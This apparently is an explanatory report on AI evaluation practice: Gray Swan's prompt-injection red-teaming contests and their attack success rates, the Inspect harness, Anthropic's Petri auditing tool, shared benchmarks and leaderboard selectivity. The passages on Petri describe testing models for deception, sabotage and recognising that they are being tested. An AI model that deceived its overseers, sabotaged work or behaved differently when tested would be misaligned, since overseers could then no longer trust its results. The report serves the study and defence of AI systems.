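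Automatic judging makes a contest of this size practical. Whereas curl's maintainers have to judge every report separately, the Arena's organisers decided once per scenario what would count as a successful attack, before the attacks began. This made them much less likely to learn about dangers they had not thought of, since participants would earn nothing for making an agent misbehave in an unexpected way.

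### How to read the success rates

Every model failed some of the time. Attacks succeeded in anywhere from 0.5% of attempts, against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, to 8.5%, against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants broke Gemini in all 37 scenarios and Opus in 13. These models are all old now, but the gap is still informative. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak, statistically insignificant relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack. They think the way a developer trains its models matters more.

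The success rates depend heavily on what counts as an attempt. Across all models, 3.2% of all attempts succeeded, compared with 12.8% of the attacks that participants submitted for judging. The chance that an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed is higher than either figure.

In other ways the competition made attacks easier than they would be in real use. Participants could see the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly what action they had to cause. The organisers also asked companies to switch off any extra filters they normally run around their models. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, and warn against reading them as measures of security in real products.

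Luck also affected the results. Each attack ran only once, and when the organisers later repeated successful attacks on the same model, many failed.

How the organisers built each scenario probably affected the results too. Attacks on coding agents succeeded 2.5% of the time, compared with 4.8% for agents that used tools such as shopping or calendar services. The coding scenarios came from records of real programming sessions, whereas an AI model had simulated parts of some other scenarios. The organisers suspect that the coding agents resisted more attacks because the realistic material resembled their safety training. If so, more realistic scenarios would have lowered some of the other attack success rates.

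### Who gets to see the attacks

A collection of 8,648 working attacks could do a lot of harm if it leaked. The organisers therefore gave different groups different parts of it:

| Recipient | What they get |
|---|---|
| The UK and US government institutes | All the competition data |
| Labs that took part | Full data on attacks against their own models and against open-weight models, which anyone can download |
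| Anyone who asks | A test of a model against the full set of 2,679 selected attacks |
| The public | The testing software, plus 95 attacks on Alibaba's Qwen that worked on no closed model |

The public therefore received about 1% of the successful attacks, chosen because they posed no known threat to the closed models. Researchers can use the software to test their own attacks.

The US institute, CAISI, took part because attackers keep adapting and fixed tests fall behind. According to its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, CAISI contributed to the method of analysis and will use the data to improve its own tests. CAISI and its UK counterpart can also compare attacks across every lab's models, which no single lab can do with the data it receives.

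That difference matters because attacks often work on more than one company's models. Dziemian and colleagues reran the 2,679 selected attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen worked on Opus. Other labs therefore have most reason to worry about attacks that beat the strongest model. Yet under the sharing rules, attacks that beat Opus go to Anthropic and the two institutes, not to Anthropic's competitors.

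Labs would probably be reluctant to take part if their rivals received a list of ways to break their products. The tests on request partly solve this, because a lab can learn how often its model fails without receiving the attacks. But its engineers would need to see the attacks, or find similar ones, to train the model against them.

### Later rounds and the $300,000 challenge

The organisers promised to repeat the competition every quarter with new scenarios, so that developers could not simply prepare for the old ones. They have repeated it more often than promised. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (Abdulhamid, Abuelsorour and colleagues, 2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists rounds in the last quarter of 2025, the first quarter of 2026, and then April, June, July and August.

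On 20 October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched the Arena with a prompt injection challenge called IPI Black. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection provided the $300,000 in prizes, seven and a half times the pool in the earlier competition. New scenarios appeared each week until 2 November. Kahn reports that participants may direct AI agents during the contest, but that anyone who ignores an agent that starts misbehaving is barred from this and later competitions.

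Another round, Hazard Hunt, followed from 16 to 27 November. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives break rates per attempt for 24 models, from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The range looks similar to the earlier one, but the models and tasks were different, so comparing the two doesn't show whether AI systems in general have become safer. By early December the company had run 19 challenges and paid out more than $1 million.

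Other companies also organise outside testers. CrowdStrike, a security company, ran a $100,000 contest in September 2026. Microsoft has instead built the External Red Team Alliance, a standing network of universities, researchers and regional experts (Siva Kumar, 2026, *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*).

### How the results reach model reports

Labs publish a report, called a system card, with each major model, and Arena results give them outside evidence to put in it. Gray Swan advertises this use on *Test Safety at Scale*, a page aimed at labs, where it offers findings "you can cite in system cards, safety reports, and regulatory submissions".

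Reflection's report on Beam, its first open-weight model, for example, includes a result from the Arena's prompt injection competition and several from Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trained partly on techniques from Arena participants. Shade made up to 200 attempts at each scenario. Reflection reports how often single attempts worked and in how many scenarios at least one attempt did. The second measure better indicates whether a patient attacker would succeed.

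Shade broke fewer than half of the biological and chemical weapons scenarios, but it broke most scenarios in the other areas, including cyberattacks and prompt injection. Reflection had commissioned the test and published the results even though some were unflattering. It also warns against close comparisons between models in the prompt injection test, because Gray Swan had trained the attacker used in that test against Claude models.

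Reflection also entered its model Beam in the IPI Black competition. Anything the contestants found can be used to improve later versions of the model and the safeguards around it, but not the copies people have already downloaded.

### When fifty people do most of the work

Gray Swan claims more than 23,000 participants on its page for labs. Fredrikson gave Kahn a figure of about 15,000, based on the Arena's Discord channel. Far fewer people do most of the attacking. In the competition with 464 participants, the 50 most active accounted for about 88% of both the attempts and the successes.

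The most widely effective group of attacks consisted of 63 nearly identical texts, all from one person, that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. If that person had not taken part, the labs might have learned about the weakness much later.

Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that a few skilled people had a disproportionate effect on the results, but they point out that most models faced between 130 and 160 different attackers, and that models with more attackers did not have clearly higher attack success rates. This is only partly reassuring. If 50 people make most of the attempts, the comparison depends on how they divided their time, and the number of people who tried each model is weak evidence of that. The random names are a better safeguard, because they prevent a skilled attacker from setting out to embarrass a particular company. But participants could still notice which model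 was easiest to break and stay with it. Gemini 2.5 Pro received 19,600 attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 received 12,000.

Quick feedback may add to this unevenness. Participants saw the agent's reply straight away, so they could tell whether a small change had brought them closer to success. People might prefer problems where they can see progress to ones where hours of work produce only refusals. The competition data show that attention was uneven, but the organisers did not test whether quick feedback was the cause. They plan to reduce the unevenness in later rounds, for example by balancing the number of scenarios of each type.

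Fredrikson says that the pool of people able and willing to attack the best models has shrunk, because models have become more robust and agents take more technical skill to attack than chatbots did. He thinks the community would be shrinking too if Gray Swan had not worked to keep it engaged. The new Arena has beginner challenges that stay open between competitions, training certificates and a route to paid testing work. An earlier training scheme had similar aims. By its launch in June 2025, the company had hired more than ten participants as contractors, according to Gray Swan (2025).

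People still take up red-teaming for fun, even though it now offers money and careers. *This AI Startup’s Army Of 15,000 Hackers Pressure Test Claude* describes a 23-year-old security engineer who began breaking models for fun and entered more than 1,000 challenges in almost a year. But prizes may weaken hobbyists' habit of sharing methods, since posting one that works before the deadline helps competitors win.

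### What the sponsors pay for

Sponsors strongly influence what red-teamers look for. Gray Swan offers labs challenges aimed at specific models and types of risk. Companies unsurprisingly pay for work on prompt injection, which is an obstacle to selling agents that read email and browse the web. Risks that threaten the public more than a company's products may not attract a sponsor.

Anthropic proposed the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, and advised on its design. Attacks on its models then had some of the lowest success rates. This isn't evidence of bias, and Anthropic may have proposed the contest because it was already working hard on the problem. But a company that helps design a test knows in advance what kind of test it will be. Google, whose model came last, is not among the design partners listed in the paper, though its AI division later co-sponsored IPI Black.

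The organisers have some protection against this problem. Meta helped to develop the scenarios, and both government institutes commented on them and on the scoring. The US and UK institutes had a more direct role in an earlier Arena contest, as co-judges (Gray Swan, 2025). The later competition also tested models from xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot, which were not sponsors. These measures don't give outsiders a vote on which risks get a prize, but governments could fund contests on the risks that companies neglect.

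What a contest rewards also matters. In HackAPrompt, a 2023 contest, nearly every level asked people to make a model print the same phrase, and Inie and colleagues wondered whether such a narrow goal had shaped participants' strategies. An Arena contest in spring 2025 rewarded speed and the number of successes, which encourages many people to take part but may also lead them to collect easy breaks on weak models. The attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 were rare and also worked on every other model, so a prize for the hardest break could give labs more useful information than the same money spread over hundreds of easy ones.

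### Automated attackers

Human contests may also be too slow. OpenAI's *GPT-Red*, published in July 2026, describes current red-teaming methods as a bottleneck that does not scale. The company trained a model to attack its other models so that it could find and fix more weaknesses before release. An automated attacker can cover every scenario evenly, including the tedious ones, and a lab can run it on an unreleased model without giving outsiders access.

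But a lab that runs its own attacker decides alone what to test and what to publish, whereas other organisations can see a contest's results. Automated attackers may also still need people. Shade learned some of its techniques from the Arena, and if fewer people compete there, it will have fewer new ones to learn.

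## Open-source evaluation software: how a common tool becomes a standard

Running the same test on several models requires an evaluation harness. Many organisations used to write their own, but more of them now share one. Although no rule requires it, groups that test AI for dangerous behaviour usually choose Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released as open source in May 2024.

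### What a harness does

A harness first loads a dataset, usually a table of prompts and correct answers. The introductory example in the documentation for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's tool, uses short stories about where people will look for things. In one, a sweater is in a bucket, Hannah moves it to the pantry, and the model has to say where Hannah will look for it.

The harness then prompts the model. In Inspect, a component called a solver controls this step. The example's solver prompts the model to reason step by step, collects an answer, and has the model criticise its own work. In tests of AI agents, the model can also use tools such as a web browser and run code in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do no damage.

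A scorer compares the final answer with the correct one, "pantry". It can look for matching text or use another model as a judge. The example uses a judge model because the answers may be long. Finally, the harness saves a log so that people can check what the model received and how it replied.

The choices made at each step can change the score. Removing the self-criticism from this example might make the model do better or worse on the same stories.

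### The same model, 49% or 64%

In 2023, users of a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, noticed something odd. LLaMA, the top model at the time, had a much lower score on MMLU than its developers had published. The leaderboard ran on lm-evaluation-harness, an open-source tool from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, while LLaMA's developers had adapted the code written by MMLU's creators. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared both programs with HELM, a harness from Stanford:

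| Model | Original code | HELM | lm-evaluation-harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

The programs used the same MMLU questions but determined the model's answer in different ways. Each question has four options, labelled A to D. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the original code compared only the probabilities of the four letters and took the highest. HELM was stricter and counted an answer as correct only if the correct letter was the most likely of all possible continuations. The EleutherAI harness compared the probabilities of the complete answers, each with its letter and full text. The prompts also differed slightly. For example, the EleutherAI harness left out the line that named the subject.

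These choices changed the ranking as well as the scores. Falcon beat LLaMA on the EleutherAI harness but lost on the other two programs. GPT-NeoX scored close to the 25% expected from random guessing on two programs, but appeared to do better than guessing on the third.

In a Hugging Face discussion, users also found a fault in how the harness split text into pieces, which put LLaMA models at a disadvantage. The harness's community then rewrote its version of MMLU to match the original, and Hugging Face began rerunning every model. The shared tool had spread an unusual scoring method across an entire leaderboard, but because its code was public, outsiders could find the cause, and one fix was enough for all its users.

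After the repair, other groups still ran MMLU in different ways. A year later, Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) found problems that made published scores hard to compare. Stanford responded with a leaderboard that used standard prompts and showed every prompt and answer.

### Who writes the tests for Inspect

According to *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals* (Husain, 2025), JJ Allaire, founder of the software company RStudio, developed Inspect during a sabbatical at AISI. A separate team runs Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made tests that AISI, the Vector Institute in Canada and Arcadia Impact in London started together in 2024. By May 2026 the collection had more than 120 evaluations, some with several tasks.

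Volunteers wrote many of the evaluations. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes five-week programmes in which one project manager supervised five to ten volunteer engineers. Each volunteer took a test from a published paper, planned how to rebuild it in Inspect, and had the manager and another volunteer review the plan. The volunteers then wrote the code and checked one another's work in pairs.

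They also ran a leading model on the new version. If its score differed from the published one by more than 5%, they had to find out why. This happened fairly often, because the papers left out details such as the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are.

Running a whole test could be expensive, so volunteers often used a random sample, capped at $100 or at 10–20% of the questions. That makes the 5% check less reliable. If a model would get half the questions right on the full test, its score on a random sample of 100 questions would be more than five percentage points off over a quarter of the time, even if the volunteer had copied the test perfectly. A faulty copy could also pass by luck. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that sampling adds noise and can miss rare cases.

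### When a test breaks

A test that worked last year can fail because the software it depends on has changed. In a funding appeal from about September 2025, Arcadia Impact wrote that a new version of a Hugging Face library had stopped some evaluations from running. Other failures were harder to notice because the tests kept running but behaved differently, gave the model faulty tools, or let it score points by cheating. Some users stopped trusting the tests and did their own checks, which duplicated work that the collection was supposed to save.

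Much of this code was written for research papers, and researchers have little reason to maintain it after publication because repairs don't lead to more papers. Inspect Evals took on the repairs, but every new test added to the work.

On 8 May 2026 Inspect Evals stopped accepting code for new tests. Its *About the Register* explains that authors now keep the code in their own repositories and submit a short file that points to it. Users install each test separately, so an update to one cannot break another. The project had also found that thorough checks on every submission put contributors off and took too much work as the collection grew. Most quality checks on registered tests now inform users rather than block submissions.

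Some checks can still keep a test out of the register. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, checks whether the test runs, is accurately described and is secure. Maintainers can overrule it and authors can appeal, according to Inspect Evals. One of the companies being tested therefore supplies a tool that helps determine which tests enter the register. The checks are mostly technical, so this gives Anthropic little influence over what people test, but an independent tool would avoid any question about that influence.

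Under the new arrangement, a register makes tests easier to find and share, but authors are again responsible for repairs and may stop making them.

The repair process for older tests in the central collection has also become more restricted. Under Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* as it stood in May, anyone could report a bug and submit a fix. An AI tool reviewed each fix before a maintainer did. If a fix might change the results, the contributor had to give the test a new version number so that people would not treat scores from before and after the fix as scores on the same test. Contributors could use AI to write code, but a human had to review and test it.

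By 23 November, only contributors the maintainers had approved in advance could submit code, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026). Anyone else who finds a fault can report it and upload logs that demonstrate it, and the maintainers then judge how serious it is. Overloaded maintainers at curl and Linux similarly asked more of the people who send reports. Restricting code submissions protects reviewers' time but turns away occasional volunteers who could have fixed the fault themselves.

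### Why evaluators gave up their own tools

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had used its own harness for tens of thousands of test runs. It switched to Inspect after a three-month trial. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* lists what the organisation expected to lose: control over the design, a tool built for its exact needs, quick new features, and perhaps weeks spent moving its old tests. In return, it would no longer have to solve problems that other groups were also solving, and it could exchange tests with partners without rewriting them.

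Apollo called Inspect a "Schelling point", an option people choose because they expect others to choose it too. Economists call the underlying mechanism a network effect. Suppose that switching takes a group six weeks of work, and that each other group already using the tool saves it two weeks through shared tests and repairs. Switching is worthwhile once more than three other groups use the tool, and each group that joins makes the decision easier for the next.

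A common tool has trouble attracting its first users because they have nobody to share with. AISI solved this by funding the core of Inspect and using the tool for its own work, so Inspect was useful before a community formed. Its developers also gave early users a lot of attention. Apollo often got answers to complex questions within hours, and many of the features it asked for appeared the next morning. That advantage can shrink as a tool becomes popular, because more users compete for the same developers' time.

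METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, built a harness called Vivaria in 2023. It has since slowed development of Vivaria and recommends Inspect for new projects (METR, *Vivaria*). In January 2026 it moved its best-known measurement, the length of task that a model can complete half the time, to Inspect. It then had to re-estimate the figures for 14 models, and they changed somewhat (METR, 2026). METR had revised the set of tasks at the same time, so the new figures alone don't show how much of the change came from the software. Having to redo earlier estimates is another disadvantage of switching for an organisation that tracks a trend over years.

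By mid-2026 more than 240 people had contributed to Inspect, and other governments' institutes had adopted it, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*. METR had built its own cloud platform on it. Academics use it too. *BenchMarker* (2026), a tool that looks for flaws in multiple-choice tests, was built on Inspect partly to encourage others to do the same.

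The EleutherAI harness spread without government backing. EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers who met online, and Hugging Face's leaderboard later gave their harness a large audience. Anyone who wanted to reproduce a leaderboard score had a reason to use the same code. Inspect has not replaced the harness or HELM. A group that only needs a model's score on a well-known exam gains little from Inspect's support for agents, so several standards can coexist.

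### Who controls Inspect

AISI paid for the development and maintenance of Inspect Evals, and the charitable funder Open Philanthropy supported the volunteer programmes. In 2025 Arcadia Impact asked AISI for enough money to double its team from the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff to three. It got enough for 1.2, partly because the contract now had to cover value-added tax. Arcadia expected to have about two-thirds of the engineering time it thought it needed to answer most bug reports and code submissions on time.

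It asked for $50,000 on Manifund, a website where individuals recommend and fund projects. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo, gave $10,000 from money he had been given to distribute, and wrote that a large funder should provide hundreds of thousands or millions. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, gave the last $20,000. AISI itself, its US counterpart CAISI, and METR were among the tests' users, but a few people with small grant budgets had to cover the shortfall, probably in part because of free riding.

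Individual contributors have similar trouble. One, whose progress report is on Manifund, wrote software that connects Inspect to other collections of tests and to outside computing services. Meridian Labs, a non-profit that Allaire founded, based parts of two of its packages on that work while the contributor was looking for another month's funding.

AISI can weaken the standard by cutting Inspect's budget, even if it doesn't want to influence anyone's tests. It has less power to force unwelcome changes on users, because Inspect is open source and others could copy the code and develop their own version, known as a *fork*. But a fork would lose much of the benefit of a shared tool unless most users moved to it together, so whoever runs the original has some room to make unpopular decisions.

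Control of Inspect has also moved partly outside government. AISI now develops it with Meridian Labs, according to the tool's documentation, and Generality Labs, a London non-profit, now maintains Inspect Evals. This should make both projects less dependent on one public budget, if the non-profits can find other money.

These tools still depend heavily on a few people. PyPI, the site from which programmers download most Python software, lists Inspect, Inspect Evals and several related tools under Allaire's account. Other people may also be able to publish new versions. An attacker who took over an account with that access could send altered code to evaluators in several countries.

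Ordinary mistakes can spread the same way. Abbas and colleagues warn that a central collection could become a single point of failure, or lead everyone to overlook the same capabilities. According to an AISI engineer quoted in Arcadia's appeal, CAISI based its version of Cybench, a test of hacking ability, on the one in Inspect Evals. If the original had a mistake that CAISI missed, both institutes might get the same wrong result, and each could take the other's as confirmation.

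### Petri: a lab gives its auditing tool away

Anthropic released Petri, a tool for testing how models behave, in October 2025. A researcher describes a situation in ordinary language, and an *auditor* model acts it out with the model being tested over many turns. The auditor can simulate tools and return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A *judge* model then scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception, flattery or cooperation with harmful requests.

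Anthropic has used Petri in its assessment of every Claude model from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. According to Anthropic, AISI used a pre-release version to build its own evaluations. AISI later made Petri a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research. In January, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, along with measures to make the tests harder for models to recognise.

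A lab has good reasons to be wary of a test that a competitor controls. The competitor chooses the situations, decides what the judge counts as bad behaviour, and can prepare its own models before anyone else sees a new version of the test. In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, saying this would keep the tool independent of any AI lab, so that others would see its results as "neutral and credible".

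Giving Petri away also makes commercial sense for Anthropic. If rivals accept Petri, Anthropic can compare its models with theirs on a common test, and a good result will be more convincing than one from a private test. The drawback is that competitors get a useful tool for free.

Anthropic's announcement mentions outside organisations that use Petri, but none that contributed code to it before the handover, so Petri is closer to a finished product that its owner gave away. Inspect, which has hundreds of contributors, is a better example of a tool that many organisations built together.

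Version 3, released with the handover, should make outside development easier because users can change the auditor and the target separately. An add-on called Dish runs the tests with the instructions and surrounding software a model would have in real use, since a model that recognises a test may behave differently. Some code written for the previous version does not work with version 3, so Meridian Labs has kept the previous version available.

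Moving Petri to a non-profit removes the most obvious conflict of interest. Its independence also depends on who funds Meridian and who approves changes to Petri's scenarios and scoring. Meridian now helps develop both Petri and Inspect, so a problem with its funding or judgement would affect much of the field.

### Making stored results comparable

Abbas and colleagues complained in 2025 that organisations were wasting computing power by repeating one another's evaluations, and called for a shared database of trusted results. In February 2026 the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers, launched Every Eval Ever, which combines such a database with a common format.

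Each record in *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) has fields for who ran the test, which model they used and how they accessed it, the settings, and what the score means, including whether higher is better. It can also include every question and answer. The format deliberately requires very few fields. A stricter one would have excluded most existing results, but this one accepts records with large gaps. In 98% of the rows, the service or software that ran the model was missing or marked unknown.

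The database keeps conflicting scores rather than choosing between them. It includes both LLaMA results from the MMLU episode, with details showing that they came from different harnesses. Nobody can edit a record once the project has accepted it, so contributors have to make corrections openly.

Keeping individual answers can reveal problems that an average hides. Batzner and colleagues repeated 14 of Stanford's HELM tests on three models and compared the results question by question. On one test, the official records for a model called Pythia contained only empty answers, all scored as zero. In the new runs, Pythia gave real answers and scored low but above zero. Someone who saw only the official average would have concluded that the model could not do the task. The format made the discrepancy visible, but researchers cannot always find the cause when details of the original run are missing.

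By 4 May 2026 the database held more than 200,000 results on 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning those tests would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. But contributors can copy scores from papers and leaderboards without the evaluator's involvement, so these totals don't measure how many labs have adopted the format. The project offers co-authorship for significant contributions, which is a stronger incentive for academics than for a company deciding whether to publish its settings.

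Hugging Face launched a system for sharing scores, Community Evals, in February 2026, the same month as Every Eval Ever. The two could have divided contributors, but the EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains how to send a score to both, with a link from the model's Hugging Face page to the full record. Developers of Drupal, the website software, have also proposed using the Every Eval Ever format for their own AI tests. They would put Drupal's extra details in a part of each record that the format leaves open for additions, so they would not need the coalition to change the format first.

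## Shared benchmarks: agreeing on a test and keeping it honest

A common harness makes a test easier to run, but people still have to agree on which test is worth running. In 2026, 8,466 teams entered two contests built on ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet designed to measure how well a system handles problems it has never seen. In the second version, ARC-AGI-2, a system sees a few coloured grids before and after a change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on the ARC-AGI-2 contest's hidden puzzles rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. The teams chose their own methods and could see which ones worked because everyone faced the same puzzles and scoring rule, and the winners published their code for others to build on.

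### Why labs take tests that nobody requires

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) says that benchmarks heavily influence what researchers study and what funders support. A good score also helps whoever achieved it. The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that runs the ARC-AGI benchmark, has seen companies quote their scores at product launches and start-ups do so when raising money.

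Competition can lead even labs with middling scores to publish them. Suppose three labs would score 80, 60 and 40 on a test, and customers know only that the average is 60. The best lab gains by publishing its 80. Customers then assume that the other two labs average 50, so the middle lab gains by publishing its 60, and customers can infer that the last lab did worse. This works only if customers notice which labs haven't published and care about what the test measures.

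Labs care about some of these scores. After OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, the company published a detailed argument that the test setup had held its model back.

### When the answers leak into training data

Language models learn from text from the internet, which often includes published benchmarks and their answers. A model that has seen a question may remember the answer without being able to solve similar problems. Researchers call this *contamination*. In 2024 a team led by the company Scale AI measured its effect by writing about 1,200 new problems to match GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic questions. Some models were up to 8% less accurate on the new problems, although the strongest models showed little difference.

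One voluntary defence is a *canary string*, a long random code that a benchmark's creators put in its files. Developers can search their training data for the code and delete any document that contains it. If a model can reproduce the code, its training data probably included it.

BIG-bench, a large collection of tests from hundreds of researchers, included such a string. In 2023 OpenAI disclosed that parts of BIG-bench had nevertheless got into GPT-4's training data by accident. OpenAI's check for contamination prevented a misleading score, because the company left the benchmark out of its reported results. A canary string also can't help when someone copies a question to another website without it, and no one can make a developer search for the string.

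Keeping the questions secret offers more protection. These results from ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* compare scores on public puzzles from the original ARC-AGI with scores on hidden ones:

| System | Public puzzles | Hidden puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Ryan Greenblatt's entry | 42% | 43% |
| icecuber, a 2020 contest winner | 39% | 17% |
| Claude 3.5 | 21% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 5% |

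On the public puzzles, icecuber scored almost as high as Greenblatt's entry, but on the hidden ones it solved fewer than half as many. Some of the drop occurred because the public puzzles were easier. ARC Prize allows for a difference of up to ten percentage points on this version of the test. The gaps for Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o fall within that margin, so they are weak evidence of contamination. icecuber's 22-point gap exceeds it, and its creator may have tuned the program to the public puzzles.

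Hidden questions don't stay entirely secret either. To test a commercial model, ARC Prize has to send puzzles to the company's servers, so it calls the set it uses for this "semi-private". It requires companies to agree not to keep the data but acknowledges that some may leak over time, so it plans to release a new version of the benchmark roughly every year. It uses another set, which very few people can access, to decide the prize competition. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation reports record scores only on these two sets.

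A model can also become familiar with a test's format. ARC-AGI represents colours as numbers. In late 2025, ARC Prize's testers noticed that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the right colour names in its reasoning, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. The model had probably learned them from public ARC material. This makes the test less unfamiliar than its designers intended, though it does not mean that the hidden puzzles had leaked.

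### When every leading model gets the top score

Between June and November 2026, ten entries from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scored exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. A test on which the best models all tie is *saturated* and can no longer show which is best.

Benchmarks now saturate quickly. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, puts a system into small games with no instructions. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8% in July, and GPT-6 Astra 99.9% in September, although with a more favourable setup. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also describes FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, as saturated at 98%, and ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, as saturated at 100%.

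It matters more for safety when a test like ExploitBench becomes too easy than when a mathematics test does. A low score on a test of dangerous skills is some evidence that a model can't do much harm with them. Once models score 100%, testers need a harder test to tell a moderately dangerous model from a very dangerous one.

Replacing a saturated benchmark is another coordination problem. Old and new scores aren't comparable, and a lab that moves to a new test early has no rivals' scores to compare with its own. Organizers of red-teaming competitions can write new scenarios for each round. ARC Prize has some of the same freedom because researchers already expect it to name the next test. It aims to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas rather than applying known ones.

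### Chatbot Arena and the scores nobody saw

A leaderboard can also mislead when the test's questions are sound. Chatbot Arena, which is unrelated to Gray Swan's Arena, ranks models by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into ratings, giving more credit for beating a strong opponent than a weak one. Because visitors write their own prompts, there is no fixed set of answers to leak.

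Singh and colleagues studied about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that a few large companies could test many unreleased versions privately and choose which one to make public. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before releasing Llama 4.

Picking the best of many results inflates a score even if nobody tampers with the votes. Suppose 27 versions of a model are equally good, and luck shifts each measured rating up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points. The average of the 27 ratings would be about right, but the highest would on average be about 20 points too high. A company that published only the highest rating would appear to have made progress when it had only tested more versions.

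The large companies also received more data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI got 20.4% of all the data from the site and Google got 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. To test how much Arena data helps, the researchers trained a model on mixtures containing different amounts of it. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a separate set of similar questions. The gain may reflect a better fit to Arena visitors' questions and preferences more than a general improvement.

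The site's list of retired models was also incomplete, with only 47 entries. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had stopped appearing without notice to their developers. Ratings depend on comparisons through shared opponents, so removing models can make the rest of the ranking less reliable.

The paper discloses that many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and that Cohere had complained to the leaderboard's operators that visitors saw its model too rarely. The researchers asked the operators to publish every score permanently, limit the number of private versions, show models to visitors more fairly, apply the same retirement rules to open and closed models, and list every model they removed.

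The operators first replied that they publish only the score of the model a company releases. Willison objected that a company could still test several models, release the one that scored best, and drop the others. The operators' answer would be stronger if they rated the released model again using only new votes, which would reduce the effect of luck on its score. But a model tuned to please Arena voters would keep its advantage, and the public still wouldn't know how many other versions the company had tried.

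LMArena, now called Arena, disputed some of the paper's numbers in a longer reply, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It objected to a claim that open-source models made up only 8.8% of the leaderboard, and put the share of open models at 40.9%. The two sides were partly counting different things. The paper attributes 8.9% of the data to fully open-source models and another 29.7% to models whose weights anyone can download, for a total of 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure. The correction has little bearing on the complaint about private testing.

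Companies can be selective in their own announcements too. OpenAI changed five figures in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra after publishing it, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The model's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, use the word "benchmaxxing" for rerunning tests under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI offered a less suspicious explanation, that settings and scores often change in the last hours before a launch. He suggested that companies explain what changed whenever they revise a published number. This would take little effort and would help readers tell a correction from a search for a better result.

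### ARC-AGI-3: the same model at 70% and 100%

Even an honest tester with secret questions has to decide what help a model may have. In ARC-AGI-3 a model has to explore each game, work out its goal, and solve it in as few moves as possible. The foundation set the human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public. Unlike a person, a language model has no record of what happened a few moves ago unless the surrounding software supplies it.

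OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the benchmark's official harness had caused GPT-5.6 Sol's poor score. The harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, and once the record of a game passed 175,000 characters, it also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI's version kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, says the model scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% with the changes in OpenAI's own tests. The difference between those two scores is the fair measure of what the settings added, and comparing 38.3% with ARC Prize's 7.8% would exaggerate it.

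Chollet mostly accepted OpenAI's point. He would rule out a harness built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. But he would allow general settings available to every customer, as long as testers clearly reported them and the cost.

The foundation now uses two harnesses. The standard one is the same for every company, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The "provider adapter" uses the company's own features for keeping hidden reasoning and shortening long conversations. Combining figures from Faisal and ARC Prize gives these scores:

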